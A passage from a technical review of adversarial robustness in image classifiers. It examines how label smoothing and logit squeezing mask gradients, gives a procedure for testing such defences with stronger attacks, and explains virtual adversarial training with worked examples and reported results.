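- DeepFool, which treats the network as linear at each step and moves towards the nearest decision boundary;
- the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Label smoothing beat ordinary training throughout, and its four versions performed similarly. The benefit varied by dataset. Under FGSM, a small MNIST network with Boltzmann smoothing kept 83.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, while the best small CIFAR-10 network kept 16.0% at a budget of 0.05.

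These tests favoured label smoothing, because the adversarially trained networks used for comparison had trained on examples made with only three PGD steps. Goibert and Dohmatob also admit in a footnote that they ran too few iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack on two set-ups, and that more would have broken the models.

Shafahi and colleagues proposed label smoothing plus Gaussian noise as a replacement for adversarial training. The noise was needed because PGD reduced their MNIST networks to 0.00% accuracy without it. With α = 0.95 and a noise level of 0.3, an MNIST network's accuracy under 40-step PGD was 60.70% after 100,000 training steps and 83.60% after two million. Adversarial training reached 93.20%.

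Their best-known result is for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. A label-smoothed network with α = 0.95 and a noise level of 30/255 kept 53.93% accuracy under 20-step PGD on cross-entropy, while the adversarially trained network kept 45.84%. PGD on the margin loss reversed the order, with 40.68% for smoothing and 46.90% for adversarial training. An attacker can choose the loss, so the fair comparison uses each network's lower figure, which puts smoothing about five points behind.

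Shafahi and colleagues also reported that smoothed networks resisted transfer attacks better than adversarially trained ones, at up to 73% against 64%. The tests were not equivalent, though. Both used adversarial examples generated on an adversarially trained network, but for the adversarially trained target, that network was a separately trained copy of itself, which usually makes the attack harder to resist.

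### The same network under stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues tested smoothing without noise much more thoroughly. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with α = 0.9, then attacked it and an adversarially trained network of the same design with input changes of up to 8/255. Their ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero under PGD.

Their multi-targeted attack restarts 18 times, each time trying to raise a different wrong class's logit above the true class's. AutoAttack's cross-entropy component takes 100 steps, which start large and gradually shrink. Output diversified initialisation, called "diversified starts" here, begins each of 20 restarts by pushing the logits in a random direction, so the starting points differ in the network's outputs as well as in their pixels.

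| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| Multi-targeted | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy component | 6.86% | 49.35% |
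| Diversified starts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples from an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Under 20-step PGD, the smoothed network appears over 20 points more robust than the adversarially trained one. With diversified starts and the same budget, the same smoothed network classifies only about one image in 700 correctly. The adversarially trained network's accuracy stays between 49% and 57% under every attack that uses its own gradients.

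The clearest evidence against the smoothed network is that transferred examples within the same budget fool it more than 90% of the time, although the attacker never used its gradients. Adversarial examples are therefore common near these images, and PGD missed most of them even with full access to the network.

The starting point also mattered in L2 tests. Fu and colleagues ran the original Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not have to begin near the image, and counted successes within a budget of 140/255. The smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the search began at the original image but only 8.49% when it began at a black one. The adversarially trained network kept 43.14% and 42.12% with the same two starting points.

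Fu and colleagues concluded that changing the starting point helps an attacker most, followed by a larger step size and then a different loss. Their experiments do not fully support this ranking. The diversified attack had 20 restarts and the PGD runs had none, so some of its advantage may come from having more attempts.

Summers and Dinneen had already seen similar behaviour in their own smoothed network. Its accuracy was 34.4% under 20-step PGD and 7.2% under 1,000-step PGD. They also attacked it with SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the network's outputs at many randomly shifted inputs. Its accuracy under SPSA was 8.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

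### Logit squeezing under the same scrutiny

Logit squeezing, which penalises large logits directly, can also appear robust under a weak attack and fail under a stronger one. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained an MNIST network with squeezing and Gaussian noise. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01. Accuracy fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of size about 0.2, and to 5.0% when that attack was repeated from 10,000 random starts. An adversarially trained network kept 88.0% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks.

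Shafahi and colleagues trained one of their squeezed MNIST networks with the same penalty weight and noise level, 0.5 for each, and it kept 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD. That accuracy was very probably also due to the weakness of the attack.

On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget of 16/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 27.0% with logit squeezing and 16.0% with adversarial training. Under a stronger attack with 400 larger steps and 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 1.7% and 6.7%, reversing the ranking.

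Shafahi and colleagues had run some of these checks on a squeezed CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255. Nine restarts lowered its accuracy under cross-entropy PGD from 52.30% to 49.86%. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy under margin-loss PGD from 49.73% to 40.94%. They regarded these drops as modest, but conceded that the network was then less robust than the adversarially trained one. Mosbach and colleagues used a different budget and network, so their results do not directly refute the 40.94%. But Shafahi and colleagues tested more steps and more restarts separately and never increased the step size, whereas the attacks that broke the other squeezed networks combined all three changes. They also did not report these checks for their smoothed networks.

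### Why PGD misses the adversarial examples

Mosbach and colleagues attribute the failure to a distorted loss surface. They plotted the loss around MNIST images and found many local maxima in which an attack can get stuck. For a network trained with a related logit penalty, they also recorded the final loss of attacks from 10,000 starts around single images. For some images, only a small share of starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake. This explains why restarts and long steps help, since a long step can carry the attack out of a local maximum.

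Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight CIFAR-10 images for their squeezed network and saw no such distortion. Such plots are weak evidence either way, because each shows only a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, and an attack may follow a path outside that slice.

In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed a more specific explanation. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, one that raises the largest wrong-class logit and one that lowers the true-class logit. If the second term is much larger, the attack mainly lowers the true-class logit, even where this leads away from the nearest misclassified input.

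Their simplest example has a single input value, which starts at 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. The true-class logit falls steeply as the input increases, so the combined gradient leads the attack to +2, where the network is still correct. The other class's logit rises gently as the input decreases, so following that logit alone would have led the attack to the adversarial example at −2.

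Label smoothing plausibly produces this imbalance because it trains all the wrong-class logits towards the same value. If ten logits always add up to zero and the nine wrong ones stay equal, each wrong-class logit has a slope one ninth as steep as the true class's. The features that make a cat look specifically like a dog contribute little to the combined gradient, although an attacker could exploit them.

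To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which term is larger in magnitude. They add up the net slopes in each group, then divide the larger total by the smaller. Adding label smoothing to ordinary training raised this ratio.

They also designed an attack, margin decomposition, that begins by following one term alone and later switches to the full margin loss. It alternates between the two terms across restarts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a smoothing parameter of 0.5 and no adversarial training, the results were:

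| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Smoothed labels | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |

This shows that the 10.86% was illusory, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Margin decomposition also starts with steps of twice the budget, whereas their PGD used steps of one tenth of it, so the larger steps may account for some of the difference. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment, which ran 20-step PGD with the same settings on different losses against four published defences with high imbalance. Following only the largest wrong-class logit worked better than following the whole margin loss on these defences, but worse on a network with standard adversarial training and little imbalance. All four defences use adversarial examples, and three also use smoothed labels. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022)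 also links heavy smoothing in adversarial training to gradient masking.

Fu and colleagues considered imbalanced gradients too absolute an explanation. They thought smoothing changes the gradient's direction so that attacks settle in a poor local solution, but admitted that they did not find out why. But their measurements fit the imbalance explanation fairly well. Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss barely affected its results, as one would expect if the true-class term dominates both losses. The multi-targeted attack keeps that term and worked less well than diversified starts, which put random weights on all the logits.

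The explanations are compatible, since an imbalance could lead an attack into a local maximum that a better starting point would avoid. The results do count against Goibert and Dohmatob's more optimistic argument that smoothing moves decision boundaries away from the data. If the boundaries of Fu and colleagues' network had moved beyond the attack's budget, no starting point could have reduced its accuracy to 0.15%.

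### Why the studies disagree about smoothing alone

Published results for smoothing without noise range from complete failure to apparent success, even under PGD. Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.00% accuracy on MNIST for α = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found 10.86%, Summers and Dinneen 34.4% and Fu and colleagues 74.83%. Summers and Dinneen also cite earlier ImageNet work by Kurakin and colleagues, in which light smoothing lowered robustness by about one point.

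Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Fu and colleagues used α = 0.9, the value at which their PGD attack was least successful, and ran PGD from a single random start. Ma and colleagues smoothed less and ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. The dataset matters too. Under 20 PGD steps, Summers and Dinneen's smoothed networks kept 1.3% accuracy on SVHN, at a budget of 12/255, and 0.2% on CIFAR-100. Fu and colleagues reported 34.23% on CIFAR-100 under PGD. No study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

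The results differ much less under the strongest attack in each study: 0.00% for Shafahi and colleagues and for Ma and colleagues, 0.15% for Fu and colleagues, and 7.2% for Summers and Dinneen, who did not try diversified starts. The studies differ mostly on how much effort it takes to break a smoothed network, and they give little reason to think that one would withstand a determined attack.

### A test procedure

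*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collects the checks that have exposed faulty defences. Together with the experiments above, these checks suggest the following procedure for testing a label-smoothed network. Every attack should use the ordinary label, the same norm and the same budget.

1. **Vary the step size and the number of steps separately.** Fu and colleagues halved the step whenever they doubled the number, which hid the benefit of longer runs. A reasonable grid runs from a tenth of the budget per step to at least two thirds, which is what broke the squeezed MNIST network. Keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues expect most gradient attacks at 8/255 to settle within 100 to 1,000 steps.
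2. **Restart from many different points.** Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starts. Random starts alone may be inefficient, since the squeezed MNIST network needed thousands, so include diversified starts as well.
3. **Target each wrong class in turn.** This makes the attack raise a particular rival's logit as well as lower the true class's. It is worth beginning some runs with the rival's logit alone, as margin decomposition does.
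4. **Add an attack that uses no gradients.** SPSA and Square Attack are suitable, but SPSA still depends on a good loss. On one of the imbalanced networks, Ma and colleagues raised its success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% by giving it the margin-decomposition losses.
5. **Transfer examples from an ordinary network.** Train the source on the same data with the same design, and use a multi-step attack. Transferred FGSM examples left Fu and colleagues' smoothed network with 50.31% accuracy, compared with 8.15% for PGD examples.
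6. **Combine the results image by image.** As in AutoAttack, an image should count as correctly classified only if it survives every attack. Reporting the lowest accuracy from any single attack misses cases in which different attacks break different images.
7. **Run the same tests on two reference networks.** An ordinary network should fall to about zero, or the attack is probably faulty. An adversarially trained network shows how far the results move for a defence that works.

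The full procedure, with 1,000 steps, ten restarts and nine target classes, requires 90,000 gradient calculations per image. Testing 1,000 randomly chosen images, as Mosbach and colleagues did, keeps the computation manageable but gives a margin of error of up to about three percentage points. Attacks can also skip images that an earlier attack has already made the network misclassify.

### Warning signs in the results

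A white-box attack with more steps, more restarts or more information should do at least as well as a weaker one. When it doesn't, it has missed adversarial examples that exist. Large gains from extra effort are also suspicious, because they suggest that still more effort would lower the network's accuracy further. In the table below, an arrow points from the first test to the second.

| Warning sign | Smoothed or squeezed network | Adversarially trained network | Source |
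|---|---|---|---|
| One step succeeds more often than 20 | 67.17% → 74.83% | 56.88% → 51.24% | Fu and colleagues |
| Accuracy keeps falling from 20 steps to 1,000 | 34.4% → 7.2% | 45.3% → 45.2% | Summers and Dinneen |
| Many restarts cause a collapse | 39.0% → 5.0% | 92.7% → 88.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy and margin loss disagree sharply | 46.82% → 19.27% | 45.84% → 46.90% | Shafahi and colleagues |
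| A gradient-free attack beats 20-step PGD | 34.4% → 8.9% | 45.3% → 45.4% | Summers and Dinneen |
| Transferred examples beat 20-step PGD | 74.83% → 8.15% | 51.24% → 85.15% | Fu and colleagues |

The network whose results differed sharply between attack losses used α = 0.95, a noise level of 40/255 and 320,000 training steps. It appears in an appendix to Shafahi and colleagues' paper, and it looks slightly better than an adversarially trained network when tested only against PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

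A network can fail without showing these signs. In Ma and colleagues' test, PGD did much better than FGSM against the smoothed network, as it should, yet the remaining 10.86% accuracy did not reflect real robustness. They then ran the standard checks for gradient masking on the four imbalanced defences. PGD beat FGSM on all four, and neither transferred examples nor SPSA beat PGD. Random sampling found no adversarial examples around images on which PGD had failed. Yet the accuracy of one of the four fell from about 73% under PGD to 45.07% under margin decomposition and 36.46% under AutoAttack. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it mechanically.

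Warning signs are also easy to explain away. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) discusses Sabre, a later defence that failed after one line of code was corrected. Sabre's designers responded to one check by saying that iterative attacks would beat single-step ones if the attacks altered only correctly classified images. They dismissed gradient-free attacks as outside the range of attackers they had considered. But such attacks are useful even when the expected attacker has full access, because they can reveal that a gradient attack is malfunctioning.

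Some of this checking can be automated. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) defines six indicators that detect problems in an attack's optimisation, and gives a procedure for fixing each problem. It tests these on more than 15 models in three application areas.

### Attacks with an unlimited budget

Defenders often show that accuracy falls to zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. Shafahi and colleagues did this for their squeezed CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 14.48% at a budget of 50/255, 2.07% at 100/255 and 0.00% at 255/255. They concluded that PGD was working properly.

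At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance against a working attack, and high accuracy at this budget means the attack is broken.

An attack's success with an unlimited budget is weak evidence that it works well at small budgets. A larger budget puts many more misclassified images within reach, so even a poor search direction eventually leads to one. At 8/255 the attack has to find one of the few directions that lead to a mistake nearby, and gradient masking interferes with that search. On Ma and colleagues' four imbalanced defences, an unlimited PGD attack succeeded on every image, but at 8/255 PGD overstated accuracy by 21 to 28 percentage points compared with the margin decomposition attack.

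A plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget is more informative than accuracy at the largest budget alone. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and plotting a curve for each of several attacks shows where their results begin to differ.

### The case for smoothing against weak attacks

Fu and colleagues still recommend smoothing where someone needs a low level of protection quickly, because it adds almost nothing to training time and stops many widely used attacks at their usual settings. Their smoothed network was also about eight points more accurate on unaltered images than the adversarially trained one. Goibert and Dohmatob also argue for smoothing because it trains faster. In their experiments, adversarial training with only three PGD steps still took at least three times as long as smoothing, and sometimes 15 times.

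This argument depends on the attacker choosing an unsuitable attack. Someone who has the network's weights can run AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Its cross-entropy component alone reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' network to 6.86%. The most natural approach for someone without the weights is to train an ordinary network and transfer examples from it, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 8.15%.

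Summers and Dinneen found much better protection against transfer attacks, which use examples made on a different network. Their smoothed network kept at least 66.7% accuracy against ten-step PGD examples from each of five differently trained source networks. No other defence they tested kept more than 56.4% against its worst source. When they made the examples with 1,000 steps on another smoothed network, their network kept 60.8%.

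Their transfer attack was fairly weak, however. Examples from one ordinary network left another with 26.8% accuracy, whereas a white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Compared with unaltered images, the same transferred examples lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by only six. The two studies also used different networks and budgets, and may have used different amounts of smoothing, so neither transfer result can replace a test on the network that someone intends to deploy.

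## Training with virtual adversarial training and what it smooths

Label smoothing constrains a network's outputs only at the training images, so the logits can still change steeply near them. At each training step, virtual adversarial training (VAT) searches near each training image for the small input change that most alters the network's output, then adjusts the weights so that the output changes less. This resembles adversarial training, but VAT does not use the true label. It takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with eight times for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

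*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to improve accuracy on new images. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) added larger experiments and a closer comparison with random noise.

### The virtual adversarial perturbation and the LDS penalty

VAT measures a change in output with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of class probabilities, p and p′:

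KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p_i log(p_i / p′_i), summed over all classes i

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on an image, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after a small change to that image. The divergence is then 0.097, even though the predicted class is the same.

Write p(x) for the network's probabilities on input x. The virtual adversarial perturbation, r_v, is the change r that maximises KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) among all changes with an L2 length of at most ε. The LDS penalty is the divergence it causes:

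LDS penalty at x = KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r_v))

VAT adds the average of this penalty to the ordinary loss, with a weight λ:

training loss = cross-entropy on labelled inputs + λ · average LDS penalty over all inputs

Local distributional smoothness (LDS) has opposite signs in the two papers. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues defined it as minus the divergence, so a higher value meant a smoother network and training maximised it. In 2017 they dropped the minus sign and minimised LDS instead. Some of the later paper's discussion still treats a higher value as smoother, which is inconsistent with its formulas.

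Adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the true class, so it needs a label for each image. VAT instead compares the network's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original. The current prediction acts as a "virtual" label, which gives the method its name and lets it use unlabelled images.

The penalty's drawback is that it measures how consistent the output is, regardless of whether it is correct. If a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, the penalty flattens the output around the wrong answer. A network that gave every input the same probabilities would have a penalty of zero. Only the cross-entropy on labelled inputs trains the network towards the right answers. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues warned that a smooth output does not imply a good decision boundary. They noted that other regularisers can also make the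 output very smooth, but reduce accuracy in doing so.

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) relates VAT to the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points. With a few simplifications, VAT amounts to a penalty on this ratio around the training images. One simplification replaces the KL divergence with a true distance, because KL(p ‖ p′) and KL(p′ ‖ p) generally differ. A known bound on the Lipschitz constant would guarantee that no small change has a large effect. VAT provides no such guarantee, because it reduces an average over the training images and only estimates the worst direction at each one.

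### Finding the most damaging direction

FGSM gets its direction from the gradient of the loss at the original image, but this doesn't work for VAT. At r = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. Because a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, the gradient with respect to r is also zero and can't be used to find the worst direction.

The curvature does differ between directions. For small r, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

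KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r, taken at r = 0. Among all changes of length ε, this expression is largest when r points along the top eigenvector of H, the direction of greatest curvature. The penalty is then about ½ε²h₁, where h₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H and equals the curvature in that direction.

For a softmax classifier, rewriting the expression in terms of the logits shows which slopes VAT reduces:

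½ rᵀHr = ½ Σ p_i p_j (r · (∇ₓ z_i − ∇ₓ z_j))², summed over all pairs of classes i and j

The gradient gap is the size of the difference in brackets. VAT therefore acts on a quantity that matters for robustness, but it weights each pair of classes by the product of their probabilities, so pairs in which either class has a probability near zero contribute little.

Calculating the top eigenvector directly would be far too slow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so H has over nine million entries, and standard methods need on the order of 3,072³, or about 29 billion, operations per image. Miyato and colleagues use power iteration instead. It starts with a random direction d, then repeatedly multiplies d by H and rescales it to length 1. Each multiplication scales d's component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the component along the top eigenvector outgrows the others.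 The method works unless d starts perpendicular to that eigenvector.

The product Hd can be estimated without constructing H, because it is the rate at which the gradient changes along d. A finite difference estimates this rate by taking the gradient at a tiny distance ξ along d, subtracting the gradient at r = 0 and dividing by ξ. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so there is nothing to subtract. Resetting the length makes the division unnecessary too. One power iteration therefore needs only one gradient calculation:

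d ← ∇ᵣ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) at r = ξd, rescaled to length 1

The second-order approximation gives the same value for r and −r. H has no negative eigenvalues, so the random start determines which sign power iteration returns. About half the time, VAT will perturb the image in the less damaging of the two directions. The difference is negligible for small ε but can be large for the values people use in practice.

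### The steps of the algorithm

For each batch of inputs, VAT works as follows:

1. Run the network on x and store its probabilities.
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
3. Run the network on x + ξd, compute the divergence from the stored probabilities, and backpropagate to the input to get the gradient g.
4. Set r = ε · g/‖g‖₂. For extra power iterations, first replace d with g/‖g‖₂ and repeat step 3.
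5. Run the network on x + r and compute the divergence from the stored probabilities. This is the LDS penalty.
6. Multiply the average penalty by λ, add the cross-entropy on the labelled inputs, and backpropagate to the weights.

The algorithm listing in the 2017 paper omits the factor ε in step 4, although the equations include it. Code that follows the listing literally would give every perturbation a length of 1 instead of ε.

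Step 6 treats the stored probabilities and the perturbation as constants, although both depend on the weights. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tried including the derivative of the perturbation and found it too volatile for effective regularisation. Ignoring the derivative improved accuracy on new images, and fixing the stored probabilities improved it further. With the probabilities fixed, the penalty can only pull the output on the altered image towards the output on the original. Terjék also found fixing them important when training an image classifier with few labels. For a network that scores how realistic generated images are, a related penalty worked better without fixing the output on the original image.

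With one power iteration, a training step needs three backpropagations: one for the cross-entropy, one to find the perturbation and one for the penalty. Miyato and colleagues therefore estimate that VAT takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. Each further iteration adds another backpropagation.

That estimate assumes that the loss and the penalty use the same inputs. In the 2017 experiments with few labels on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, each step used 32 labelled images for the cross-entropy and 128 images for the penalty. Each step therefore took 288 single-image backpropagations, nine times as many as training on the 32 labelled images alone.

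### Logistic regression as a worked example

Logistic regression makes the penalty easy to calculate. It has two classes and a single score z = w · x + b, and gives the first class a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The second-order approximation from 2015 is

LDS penalty ≈ ½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of the weights. This has the same form as the approximate penalty from Gaussian noise in the section on label smoothing, with ε in place of the noise level.

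Suppose ‖w‖ = 4 and ε = 0.1. At p = 0.5, the penalty is ½ · 0.25 · 0.01 · 16 = 0.02. At a score of 4, the probability is 0.982 and p(1 − p) is 0.0177, so the penalty falls to about 0.0014. The penalty is 14 times smaller where the prediction is more confident, even though the score is equally steep at both points.

The table compares the approximation with the exact divergence. The worst perturbation is parallel to w, so it changes the score by 0.4 when ε = 0.1 and by 4 when ε = 1.

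| Score | ε | Approximate penalty | Exact, if the score falls | Exact, if the score rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The approximation is good when the perturbation changes the score by much less than 1, but it is badly wrong in the last row. A perturbation that lowers the score from 4 to 0 moves the input to the decision boundary and has an exact penalty of 0.60, more than four times the estimate. The opposite perturbation has a penalty of 0.05. Power iteration picks between them at random, so half the training steps would apply less than a tenth of the penalty the definition requires.

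VAT uses the approximation only to choose the direction of the perturbation. It then runs the network on the perturbed input and computes the exact divergence, so a poor approximation can lead to the wrong perturbation but does not distort the penalty for that perturbation.

### Confident predictions

Like the penalty from Gaussian noise, the LDS penalty can fall because the network becomes more confident, without becoming any flatter. In the example with ε = 0.1, doubling both w and b raises the score at the confident input from 4 to 8 and lowers the approximate penalty from 0.0014 to 0.0001, but makes the classifier no more robust. On inputs that are already easy, larger logits also lower the cross-entropy with an ordinary label, so this rescaling can reduce both parts of the training loss.

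An input within ε of the decision boundary still incurs a penalty as the classifier grows more confident. For example, when ‖w‖ = 4, an input with a score of 0.2 is 0.05 from the boundary. With ε = 0.1, a perturbation towards the boundary carries the input across it and gives a penalty of 0.02. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the penalty to 1.5, because the classifier then switches from one fairly confident answer to the other. The penalty therefore discourages boundaries that pass within ε of the training inputs, as long as the search picks the right direction.

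In logistic regression, the search can only get the sign of the direction wrong. A deep network's logits can bend between x and x + r, so the direction of greatest curvature at x may not point towards the nearest boundary. The search is least reliable at confident images, where the curvature is tiny and rounding errors can affect the direction it finds. Very large logits cause a similar weakness in cross-entropy attacks.

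Terjék removed the probability weights from the penalty by replacing the KL divergence with the mean squared difference between the logits, so a steep slope counts equally whether the prediction is confident or uncertain. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.46% to 83.54%. Terjék also drew the perturbation length at random from 1 to 10 instead of fixing it at 8, so the gain may not come from the change of divergence. This version was not tested under attack.

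### Choosing the settings

Miyato and colleagues recommend tuning ε first and leaving λ at 1, as they did in all their main experiments. For small ε, the weighted penalty is about ½λε²h₁, so only the product λε² matters, and doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling λ. For larger ε the two are not interchangeable, because ε also determines how far from each image the network's predictions have to stay consistent.

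In the 2017 experiments, the best ε for MNIST with all the labels was 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the ε with the best validation accuracy produced virtual adversarial examples that the authors called "on the verge of total corruption". Larger values lowered accuracy by smoothing the output over images that no longer looked natural.

In *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Suzuki and Sato (2020) explain the trade-off geometrically. If ε is small, two images of the same class may be more than 2ε apart, so nothing encourages the network to classify them alike. If ε is too large, a perturbed image may really belong to another class. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, they measured an error of 13.68% at ε = 6 and 14.31% at ε = 10. Raising ε gradually from 0 to 10 during training reduced the error to 13.26%, because the network also learned to be consistent at intermediate distances.

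These values of ε can't be compared directly with an attacker's L2 budget of 0.5, because both studies whitened the CIFAR-10 images. Whitening removes correlations between pixels and rescales each pattern of variation by how much it varies in the data. A change of fixed length in the whitened image can therefore be large in pixels if it alters the overall brightness, but tiny if it alters fine detail. Someone who wants protection within a pixel budget should measure the perturbation in pixels and treat whitening as the network's first layer.

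The probe size ξ was 10⁻⁶ in all the 2017 experiments. Terjék changed it and saw no significant effect on any task. A value this small can cause trouble in single-precision arithmetic, though. Spread over 3,072 inputs, a probe of length 10⁻⁶ changes each value by about 0.00000002. Near a pixel value of 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are at least three times that far apart, so rounding removes much of the probe. Comparing the output with and without the probe is a useful check.

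Using more than one power iteration did not reduce the error. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured errors of 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four, differences well within the variation between training runs. They concluded that the largest eigenvalue must be much larger than the second largest, but warned that this may not hold for every dataset and network.

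The formula in terms of logits suggests another reason. With ten classes, all the differences between logit gradients lie in a space of at most nine dimensions. One multiplication by H removes everything outside that space, however many pixels the image has. If one eigenvalue dominates the other eight, d already points mostly along its eigenvector. If all nine are equal, every direction in the space is equally damaging. With two classes, the space has only one direction, so a single iteration finds it exactly. This reasoning is much weaker for 1,000 classes, because up to 999 directions remain.

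### Comparison with random perturbations

Without power iteration, the perturbation is a random vector of length ε. Miyato and colleagues call this random perturbation training. It needs one fewer backpropagation per step, and they use it to test whether searching for a damaging direction is worth the extra computation.

The two methods penalise different properties of the Hessian. A random direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so for small ε its average penalty is

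½ε² · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n) / n

for n input values, where h₁ to h_n are the eigenvalues of H. Random perturbations thus penalise the sum of the eigenvalues, whereas VAT penalises the largest. Reducing the sum doesn't necessarily help with the worst direction, which is the one an attacker would choose.

A random perturbation also has much less effect than an adversarial one of the same length. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but with ten classes at most nine eigenvalues are above zero, so the average penalty from a random direction is at most 9/784, or about 1.1%, of the penalty in the worst direction. A random perturbation has to be at least nine times longer to match it. Miyato and colleagues accordingly searched for the best ε between 1 and 50 for random perturbations on MNIST, and between 0.05 and 5 for VAT.

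Random directions also make training noisier, because the penalty varies from one draw to the next. On MNIST, the relative variation in the penalty's training gradient was up to three times as large as with VAT. Miyato and colleagues tested whether this noise explained VAT's advantage by averaging nine random perturbations at every step, which made the variation similar at the start of training. They also raised λ to 7, the best value they found. The network still did worse than one trained by VAT with a single perturbation and λ = 1. They kept ε at 2.0 for both methods in this test, which may have been too small for random perturbations, but VAT also did better in their main comparison, where they tuned ε separately for each method.

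### Accuracy on unaltered images

The table gives test errors, in per cent, from the 2017 experiments. For the columns with 100, 1,000 and 4,000 labels, the models also trained on the remaining training images without labels, and the SVHN and CIFAR-10 results in those columns come from the smaller of two networks. The adversarial training takes a single gradient step in L2, so it is much weaker than training with PGD.

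| Training | MNIST, all labels | CIFAR-10, all labels | MNIST, 100 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 1.11 | 6.67 | – | – | – |
| Random perturbations | 0.84 | 6.30 | 6.81 | 8.41 | 18.56 |
| Adversarial training | 0.71 | – | – | – | – |
| VAT | 0.64 | 5.81 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 14.87 |

With all the labels, VAT reduced the number of mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test images from about 111 to 64. It did slightly better than adversarial training, although it did not use the labels to choose its perturbations. The relative improvement on CIFAR-10 was smaller, about 13%, and network design mattered more. A 190-layer DenseNet had already reached an error rate of 3.46% without VAT.

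VAT helped much more when labels were scarce. In the 2015 experiments, an MNIST network trained on 100 labelled digits misclassified 21.98% of the test images. Adding VAT on the unlabelled digits reduced this to 2.33%. Random perturbations also helped in the later experiments, but less reliably. Their 6.81% error in the table varied by 1.30 points between runs, compared with 0.03 for VAT.

Unlabelled images help because they show where the data lie. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the decision boundary cuts through groups of neighbouring points, and the LDS penalty is largest near the boundary. Training reduces the penalty by moving the boundary into the gaps between groups, so the few labelled points determine the class of all the points around them. This works only if the classes form separate groups.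 Where two classes overlap, VAT may still push the boundary to a sparse region, but that region may not separate the classes.

For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues also tried adding the entropy of the network's predictions to the loss. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so minimising it makes predictions more confident, whereas label smoothing makes them less confident. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the entropy term reduced the larger network's error from 14.18% to 13.15%, and from 11.36% to 10.55% when training images were randomly shifted and mirrored. Minimising entropy also shrinks the probability weights in the LDS penalty, so a setting that improves accuracy on unaltered images may leave steep slopes around images the network classifies confidently.

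### Later re-evaluations

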